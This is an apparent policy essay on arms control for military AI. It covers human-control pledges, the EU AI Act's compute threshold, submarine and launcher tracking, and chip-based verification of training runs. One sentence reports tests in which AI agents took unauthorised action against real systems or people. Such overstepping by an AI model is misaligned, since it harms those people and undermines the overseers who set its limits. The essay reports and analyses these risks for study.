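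Governments could apply some of this to AI. They could prohibit any model a state intends to use to disable another state's nuclear command, and they could list the abilities that deserve the closest scrutiny, as AI companies have begun to do.

AI has no equivalent of the quantity test, however. A state with one copy of a model can make as many more as it likes, and no number of copies is too many for a peaceful purpose. The same copy can repair the state's own networks or search a rival's for weaknesses. Inspectors would also have no physical traces to find like the ones chemicals leave in pipes and soil. The main record of what a model has done is a log, which the operator controls and can delete.

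The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a purpose test can fail without lists or inspections. It permits biological agents only in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. The Soviet Union joined, then built a large secret weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A purpose test for AI would start out closer to this treaty than to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has both lists and inspections.

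### What governments have promised about AI

The American government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than fifty governments, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Endorsing governments agree to review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems for clearly defined tasks and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not forbid any particular use.

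The first version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that sentence before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise a year later. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the White House's written account, in which they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers the decision itself, but not an AI system that judges whether radar signals show an attack. The dropped sentence would have covered such a system. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t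 give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Sullivan called the principle "a good place to start".

A human can make the final decision and still have little real control over it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that AI may leave commanders too little time to think and present them with a preset list of responses. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own. Kimball considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it.

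Xi and President Donald Trump later discussed AI at two summits in late 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, both governments put two commitments in writing. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet contains the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although China's list refers to AI. Lonergan reports that Beijing also said, in a separate account of the meeting, that "AI must be kept under human control".

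On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials did not put this expectation in writing.

The strongest statement came after the second summit, in Shenzhen, when Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying, more weakly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when an AI system chooses a single target, while the second would let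 a human approve an operation and leave every later choice to machines.

Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China described it more vaguely, saying only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since China's foreign ministry had confirmed his remarks about starting an AI dialogue earlier in the year, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. But neither government has explained how the November agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military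 AI*, so nobody can yet say what would violate it.

Lonergan classes the September commitments as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. She argues that they are not arms control, because they restrict nothing and include no way to check compliance. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks, but neither navy gave up any ships.

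The incident channel could help in a similar way. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten rounds of testing in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. If an agent strayed into a rival's military network during a crisis, a quick explanation through the channel might stop the rival from treating it as an attack. The two governments would have to agree on which events to report, but not on which uses of AI are stabilizing.

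### Europe's move from uses to models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as hiring and marking exams. Sorting by use works for a program that ranks job applicants, but it works badly for the model behind ChatGPT, which has no particular use until someone gives it a task.

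Legislators therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted the law in 2024. Every developer of such a model must document it and inform the companies that build products on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Schwab and colleagues explain that a separate layer of rules might be needed because training gives a model its dangerous abilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and no single product reveals them all.

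The European Union kept its rules on uses, so this added to its approach without changing the principle. The Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is indirect evidence about arms control. The same problem would still arise in a military agreement. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, counting the European Union as one, and found that prohibitions address what people do with AI nearly four times more often than what AI can do. They conclude that enforcement has to wait for harm. A consumer regulator can often accept that delay because it can fine a company afterwards, but a government that has just lost contact with its nuclear forces can't wait for a ruling.

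### When a government refuses a supplier's limits

A developer can write limits on use into its contracts and build safeguards into its model, but a customer may refuse those limits. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it shut a supplier out of defence contracts.

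The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

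The dispute weakens the idea that suppliers could police an agreement between states. A supplier that can detect or block a forbidden use has some power over a military's tools, and the Pentagon treated that power as a threat. But the dispute does not show that governments reject all limits on use. Bessent announced the agreement on human involvement less than two months after the appeals ruling, and a government can accept a limit it sets for itself and refuse one from a contractor without contradicting itself.

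### Changing the use without changing the model

Lamberth and Scharre raise a serious problem for their own approach. If only software separates a permitted system from a banned one, a state can update the software as soon as the inspectors leave. A general-purpose model may not even need an update, because an operator who has been using it to find flaws in the country's own networks can give it the address of another country's network instead.

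They suggest monitoring the software continuously or building the limits into the hardware. They also note that monitoring could itself cause alarm, for example if a routine update on the eve of a conflict looked like a violation. A rival that can't see how a model is used will plan for what it could do, which is the main reason for judging capabilities.

Verification matters less when a state would limit a use out of self-interest. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war against orders. The United States stated a policy of human control over nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, two years before Biden and Xi agreed on the principle. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting AI make launch decisions, though they have not made formal commitments. The lack of formal commitments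 may not matter much, because Lamberth and Scharre find that a rule's legal status has had little effect on whether states keep it, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters more.

Self-interest, however, can guard against only some of the uses that matter. An owner has reason to avoid a machine that launches missiles without permission, because it endangers the owner. But a system that tracks a rival's submarines mainly endangers the rival, and its owner gains an advantage from using it in secret. Threats of retaliation do little to deter this tracking if the rival can't tell that it has begun.

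Even the interest in human control depends on circumstances. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack can let people take their time assessing a warning, but if it expects to lose them within minutes, it may decide that people are too slow.

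## The case for judging military postures

Whether people can assess a warning in time depends heavily on where a state keeps its missiles. Suppose one government has missile submarines hidden at sea and another keeps its entire arsenal at a few known bases, and both use the same AI model to spot missile launches in satellite data. The first can use the earlier warning to check whether the alarm is false, since its submarines would likely survive an attack. The earlier warning gives the second time to fire its missiles before they are hit.

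People who would judge postures conclude from cases like this that a capability's effect on stability depends on the forces it meets and on how their owners have arranged and readied them. A navy could also use the same undersea sensors and software either to follow a rival's missile submarines out to sea through a strait or to keep hunters away from its own submarines near their bases. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Russia and China could use such networks protectively because their submarines generally operate close to home. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise expects AI to have no uniform effect on deterrence.

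### Evidence from earlier technologies

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) tests a similar idea on land battles. It argues that "force employment", the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment, has mattered more and more since 1900 as weapons have become deadlier. Soldiers who spread out and use cover can survive fire that would destroy soldiers in the open, so a new weapon can have opposite effects on armies that fight differently. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, Biddle chose cases that seemed to favour rival explanations based on numbers or technology. They include the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, when machine guns and artillery supposedly favoured defenders, and Operation Goodwood, a failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in 1944. Biddle's theory explained the results better than its rivals did. However, it concerns who wins battles,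 so it can only suggest what might make a government start a war.

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge uses three Cold War cases to examine whether new technology makes a war more likely to escalate. She concludes that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". One case is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* explains that NATO adopted it when the technology for carrying out the threat was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had caught up, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If the weapons had been driving the policy, policymakers should have become more willing to escalate as the technology improved.

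In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises Talmadge as arguing that technology can accelerate escalation, but that the pressure to escalate comes from political and military decisions. Leaders also decide which technologies to develop.

Three cases are not many, and the concession that technology is "sometimes necessary" for escalation is significant, because limiting a necessary technology would have prevented the escalation. An article in South Asian Voices also questions how well lessons from the superpowers apply to India and Pakistan, which share a contested border, differ greatly in strength and often skirmish. A weapon that seems to give an advantage to whoever strikes first could be more dangerous there, although the article still identifies policy and strategy as the likely main causes of escalation.

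### Why insecure states may take more risks with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies this kind of reasoning to nuclear-armed states that are deciding how far to rely on AI. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike force, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways. AI can offer speed and endurance, but with some loss of reliability. A state that expects to be able to retaliate anyway has little reason to accept that trade-off, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war might, for example by letting software assess warnings with few people involved.

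American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core of the nuclear system. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber. Russia, by contrast, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than secure ones do.

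Russia fits this argument imperfectly. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional forces being weaker than America's. He also suggests that authoritarian rulers may like automation because they distrust their own soldiers, which could be true even if their missiles are secure. He acknowledges that militaries have only begun to adopt AI, so there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim.

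How far people trust a technology also changes over time, and Horowitz describes three stages.

In the first stage, users trust a system more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when they had correct information. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews fired on their own side after trusting a system that misidentified what it was tracking.

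The second stage is a trust gap, in which the technology has improved but people still doubt it. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loading ones were already mature. In a nuclear crisis, officers who trusted a good system too little might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm.

In the third stage, calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the system can do. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for stability. He adds that a little distrust may be healthy in missile warning, because a sceptical officer offers some protection when the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

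An AI warning system could therefore be dangerous when a military first adopts it and helpful ten years later, even if the system has barely changed. Calibration may be harder with general-purpose models because developers replace them so often. Officers who have learned where one model fails may know much less about its successor.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI would threaten second-strike forces most directly by helping a rival find them. Of these forces, missile submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Listening is difficult because only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are quiet compared with the background noise. Winter-Levy mentions that submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect.

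AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. A model could compare sonar recordings with readings from magnetic detectors, which pick up the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field. It could add satellite radar images of the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface. Several of these signals together could be convincing even if none is convincing alone. Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry some of the sensors, and others could be placed in narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

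The physical obstacles are severe. Small underwater vehicles have little power and cannot communicate far without risking detection. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters that the rival patrols. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but Horowitz notes that monitoring even these would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. And the attacker has to find every submarine at about the same time, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's estimate.

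Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through a single northern gap to reach the open Atlantic. The United States never tried to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land. This supports the case for judging postures, because the danger from tracking submarines depended on what other forces the Soviet Union could retaliate with.

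Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting or bridges and in tunnels. Drones could watch for them over long periods, and AI could combine the drones' images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the trucks in near-real time. The attacker would still have to send each location to a weapon and get the weapon there before the truck moved. If a truck travels at speed *v* for a time *t*, it could be anywhere within a circle whose area is

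area = π(*vt*)²

A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour, or about 310 after a quarter of an hour. Halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter, so faster processing would be a real advantage. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more data does not necessarily solve the problem. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains Geist's two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, possibly because the enemy planted it, and analysts need a theory of which reports to ignore before they can interpret the rest. The second, from computer science, is that many different arrangements of forces could fit the same sensor readings, and the work of finding the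 right one can outgrow any available computing power.

Lin cautions that the mathematical result applies to the worst case, which an attacker may never face, and that an approximate answer often takes far less computing than an exact one. The theory therefore cannot guarantee that any particular missile will stay hidden, and much depends on what its owner does to hide it.

### Countermeasures to a disarming strike

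In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon discusses the many ways states can keep their weapons hidden. He argues that even an AI far more intelligent than people would be unlikely to make its owner confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear rival.

One countermeasure is randomization. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide which valley the launchers will move to, a rival's AI cannot predict the result, however intelligent it is, because it has no information about the toss. A state can also use decoys. If it mixes 20 launchers with 80 convincing dummies, an attacker who can't tell them apart has to hit all 100 to be sure of destroying the real ones. A state can also disconnect its nuclear command systems from other networks more thoroughly, and protect its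 messages with random codes printed on paper. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that the United States and Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy forces hunting them could not follow.

A disarming strike also involves thousands of uncertain steps that no government can rehearse together against a real opponent. Suppose that 1,000 steps must all succeed and that each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of success. The chance that they all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A real plan would have backups for some steps, but the planners would not know the true reliability of each step.

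Some of these countermeasures would create new dangers. Fearon suggests that a state worried about missile defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. This might preserve the state's ability to retaliate, but the rival would have good reason to panic if it found one.

Fearon's conclusion applies to states with "well-postured nuclear forces", so it partly depends on posture. He accepts that AI could improve an attacker's chances against forces as they are arranged today, but he expects the threatened state to respond and warns that the response could itself be expensive and dangerous.

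AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* makes the more worrying argument that AI-assisted research could change the situation by the mid-2030s if one state gets far enough ahead. The disagreement depends largely on whether the defender has time to adapt. Lin argues that the defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can use AI to test countermeasures on them. But if the attacker made a sudden breakthrough, the defender would have to face it with the forces and arrangements it already had.

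### How many launchers survive

A hypothetical example shows how much posture can matter. Suppose AI tracking gives an attacker a 0.7 chance of destroying each of a rival's mobile launchers, and the rival needs ten survivors to retaliate. As in the earlier cyberattack calculation, a state with 100 launchers expects 30 to survive, while a state with 20 expects only six. If the smaller state disperses its launchers more widely, lowering the attacker's chance of destroying each one to 0.4, it can expect 12 to survive, more than the ten it needs.

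| State | Launchers | Chance of losing each | Expected survivors | Chance that at least ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 100 | 0.7 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| Smaller, before dispersal | 20 | 0.7 | 6 | About 5% |
| Smaller, after dispersal | 20 | 0.4 | 12 | About 87% |

The attacker has the same AI in every row. That AI hardly threatens the larger state, and it threatens the smaller state much less after that state disperses its launchers, even though it has bought no new ones.

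The smaller state still has reason to worry. Even after dispersal, there is about a 13 percent chance that fewer than ten launchers survive. Launchers on open roads are harder to guard, and a rival that sees them leave their bases during a crisis may conclude that an attack is coming.

The figures in the last column of the table hold only if each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Large numbers offer little protection if all the launchers share a weakness, such as a hackable network that holds their locations. In the extreme case, where one breach has a 70 percent chance of exposing all the launchers and otherwise exposes none, the larger state has the same chance of losing all 100.

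### Launch on warning and false alarms

The smaller state could instead leave its launchers where they are and adopt launch on warning. Tracking the launchers would then gain the attacker nothing, but the smaller state might launch in response to a false alarm, which a state that could wait would have time to discover.

Serious false alarms have occurred. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a bear intruded on a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alerts across the region. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts that an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided it was a malfunction and reported it as one.

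Suppose, in another invented example, that a state has one serious false alarm every two years and its leaders have a 1 percent chance of acting on each. The chance of an accidental launch is then about 0.5 percent a year, or about 14 percent over 30 years (1 − 0.995³⁰). Whether that risk is worth accepting depends on how likely a disarming attack would otherwise be, which the government can only guess.

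AI could reduce this risk by recognising false alarms, or by detecting real launches sooner and giving leaders more time. It could also increase the risk. Developers would have to train a warning model mostly on simulated attacks, because there is little data on real ones. A military that trusted the model too much might remove the watch officers or train them to defer to it. Launch on warning makes this automation bias more dangerous because it leaves little time to notice a mistake. Governments' promises so far to keep humans in control would not prevent a mistaken launch, since a person can give the order to fire on a false warning.

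Threatened states may also let commanders in the field fire nuclear weapons without a new order from national leaders, which strategists call pre-delegation. This protects a state against an attack on its leaders or communications, but it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Horowitz argues that AI could push states towards both practices even if nobody uses it to hunt their missiles, because they may fear losing a faster conventional war before they have time to think.

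Karl Mueller of RAND, who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, believes there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. That is somewhat reassuring, but most past leaders had far more time to correct a mistake than launch on warning would allow.

### When posture is hidden or responds to a rival

Parts of a state's posture can change quickly. Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime". This took an order rather than years of construction. Other parts are secret. A rival may not learn whether a state has adopted a launch-on-warning plan until that state launches its missiles. Horowitz notes that outsiders also cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is.

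An agreement could concentrate on the parts of posture that are slower to change and easier to see, such as the number of submarines a state has. But the number and location of a state's launchers don't show whether it would wait out an attack or fire on warning, and that may matter more than how many it has.

Posture also depends on what rivals can do. Acton (2018) describes growing concern in China and Russia that they might be unable to deter a non-nuclear American first strike, partly because a nuclear response might not be credible. Talmadge has argued that if a conventional war with the United States threatened China's retaliatory force, China might see limited nuclear escalation as its least bad option, despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. In that case, an American capability would help push China towards escalation. In the invented example, if the attacker's chance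 of destroying each launcher were only 0.1, the smaller state could expect 18 launchers to survive, so it would have little reason to disperse or to fire on warning.

This objection is largely right. Judging posture alone is not enough, because the chance of losing a launcher depends on both the attacker's technology and the defender's arrangements. Posture still has a practical advantage, because a government can move its own launchers without anyone's permission but usually cannot stop a rival from improving an AI model.

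### When leaders are wrong about AI

The survivor calculation assumes that governments know the numbers, but governments will have to act on what they believe. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. A government that expects AI to make a rival unbeatable might attack the rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers first, even if Fearon is right that the AI could never have delivered a reliable disarming strike.

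Uncertainty tends to restrain an attacker, who cannot test the plan, but the defender may still prepare for an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether an American president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president might well doubt the system, but Chinese leaders could not count on that and might prepare for a president who trusted it.

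Mueller does not consider a large war likely, because its costs would be obvious to everyone. He thinks smaller attacks are harder to deter, such as sabotage or cyberattacks for which a government hopes to deny responsibility, and these could escalate if the victim discovered who was responsible. He advises the country that leads in AI to protect its facilities, talk to its rival and avoid exaggerating the technology's military potential. He concedes that avoiding exaggeration is difficult for the American government, because AI companies have more influence than it does over what people believe and have strong reasons to make bold claims to investors.

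## The case for limiting computing power

Governments can find out roughly how much computing power a rival has, even though they may not know what to believe about its AI. Epoch AI, a private research group, publishes such estimates without having the power to inspect anyone. Its list of reports, *Our latest work*, includes one from November 2026 estimating that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers use for research, for training and for running finished models.

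Supporters of compute limits argue that if states can't sort AI by its abilities, agreements should govern the computing hardware that all advanced models need. A treaty could cap the number of chips each side owns or the compute used to train any single model, or it could only require each side to declare its largest training runs. One country can also refuse to sell chips to another, which, unlike a treaty, doesn't require the other's consent.

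### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out most of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains data or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip can do only a limited amount of work at a time. Its owner can also cut off a user by disconnecting it. Chips have known specifications, so an inspector who counts them can calculate the most work they could do.

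Large training runs are hard to hide. A data centre for training a leading model can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and draw over 100 megawatts of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Few companies can supply the chips these data centres need. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

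Sastry and colleagues concentrate on training because a finished model is much harder to control. One copy needs relatively little compute to run, and someone could steal a copy even if the developer never publishes the model. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal which models it is training.

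### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Parameters are the network's adjustable connection strengths, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

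A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The formula ignores some details, such as the extra work that very long texts require, but these usually make little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula includes only the active parameters.

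An inspector can also start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

A leading chip of 2024 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, and training typically achieves 20 to 60 percent of that. At 40 percent, 10,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and train the example model in about 35 days.

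Each method provides a check on the other. A developer that declares a small model but has run 10,000 chips for a year would need to explain the discrepancy. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates usually agree and differ by no more than a factor of two, even when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs.

### The threshold in European law

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The example model, at a reported 1.2 × 10²⁵, is 20 percent over the threshold. But guidelines from the European Commission (2025) allow developers' estimates to be off by up to 30 percent, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁵. A treaty with a hard cap would need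 a rule for estimates whose margin of error spans the cap.

Crossing the European threshold brings extra duties but no ban. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. European regulators thus use compute to decide which models to examine more closely. The choice of threshold would matter much more in a treaty cap, because it would determine which models may exist.

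The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The threshold itself has become outdated. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold each year. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 50 times the threshold. Leading companies increasingly keep these figures secret, so there may well have been larger runs.

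Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Epoch AI has already identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany have pushed to raise that threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update in April 2026.

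Counting compute model by model has become harder too. Erben and colleagues point out that developers update their models so often that a regulator may struggle to tell a new model from a modified old one. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead, with a trigger such as its spending on AI research. That year, California passed a law that combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

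If regulation applies to the developer, officials do not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, and they can examine the company's security and its internal use of AI. This approach suits a government with authority over the company. Between rival states, however, the developer may be a defence ministry, and knowing who built a model does not show whether it threatens anyone's second-strike force.

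### A limit on every kind of AI

The amount of computing power a state uses indicates how much AI it builds, but not what kind. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. A cap on compute would therefore restrict models for designing medicines as much as models for designing weapons, and software that recognises false alarms as much as software that tracks missile launchers. Compute limits are an alternative to sorting AI into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds.

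Limiting computing power may be enough for arms-race stability. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set equal ceilings on tanks without anyone deciding whether a tank was offensive. If two states mainly fear that the other will build better models faster, equal limits on compute could relieve the pressure on both. Crisis stability is harder because it depends on whether a particular capability threatens particular nuclear forces, and a limit on the quantity of compute could leave that threat in place.

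Governments would also give up more under a low cap on training compute than they did under the 1972 ceiling on radars, because their companies, hospitals and laboratories want better general-purpose models too.

### Checking compliance from inside the chip

Shavit proposed a way to check training runs in three steps.

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the neural network in the chip's memory.
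2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training would really have produced the snapshots.
3. Countries that make chips track each one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could also use the same records to check, in Shavit's examples, whether the training data contained code for breaking into computers or whether the finished model scores above an agreed level on a test. An agreement based on such checks would again sort models by capability, using evidence from the chips. The proposal leaves several technical problems unsolved, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

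*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done. The second processor could also enforce rules, such as by blocking unauthorised large training runs. If two blocs did not trust each other's hardware, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

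An international body would oversee production, keep a register of chips and take some apart for testing. If it tests one chip in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one of *n* sabotaged chips is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The test has about a 10 percent chance of detecting the sabotage if 100 chips have been tampered with, about 63 percent for 1,000, and almost 100 percent for 10,000. Secret training on a large scale would take thousands of chips, so this test alone would probably expose it. But Aarne and Petrie warn that stealing a powerful model may require tampering with only one device, and once the model is outside the system, the thief can run it on ordinary hardware.

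They also acknowledge that no such device could recognise malicious use, because searching a network for flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

### How well compute predicts capability

A compute limit restrains capability only as long as greater capability requires more compute. Every year, better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ operations achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁵.

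The rate of improvement is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, collects three estimates of about threefold to fourfold a year. One, from *The Price of Progress* (2025) by Gundlach and colleagues, measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score on a capability index. The result depends on subjective weights for the scores, but even a much lower rate of progress would quickly make a fixed cap on compute obsolete.

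| Time after a model first needs 10²⁵ operations | Compute to match it, at 3 times a year | Compute to match it, at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods help the biggest developers too. Whoever has the most compute will still have the most capable models, and can use them to build defences against weaker models. An agreement would then need to govern only the most advanced models at any time, and the parties would keep renegotiating the threshold.

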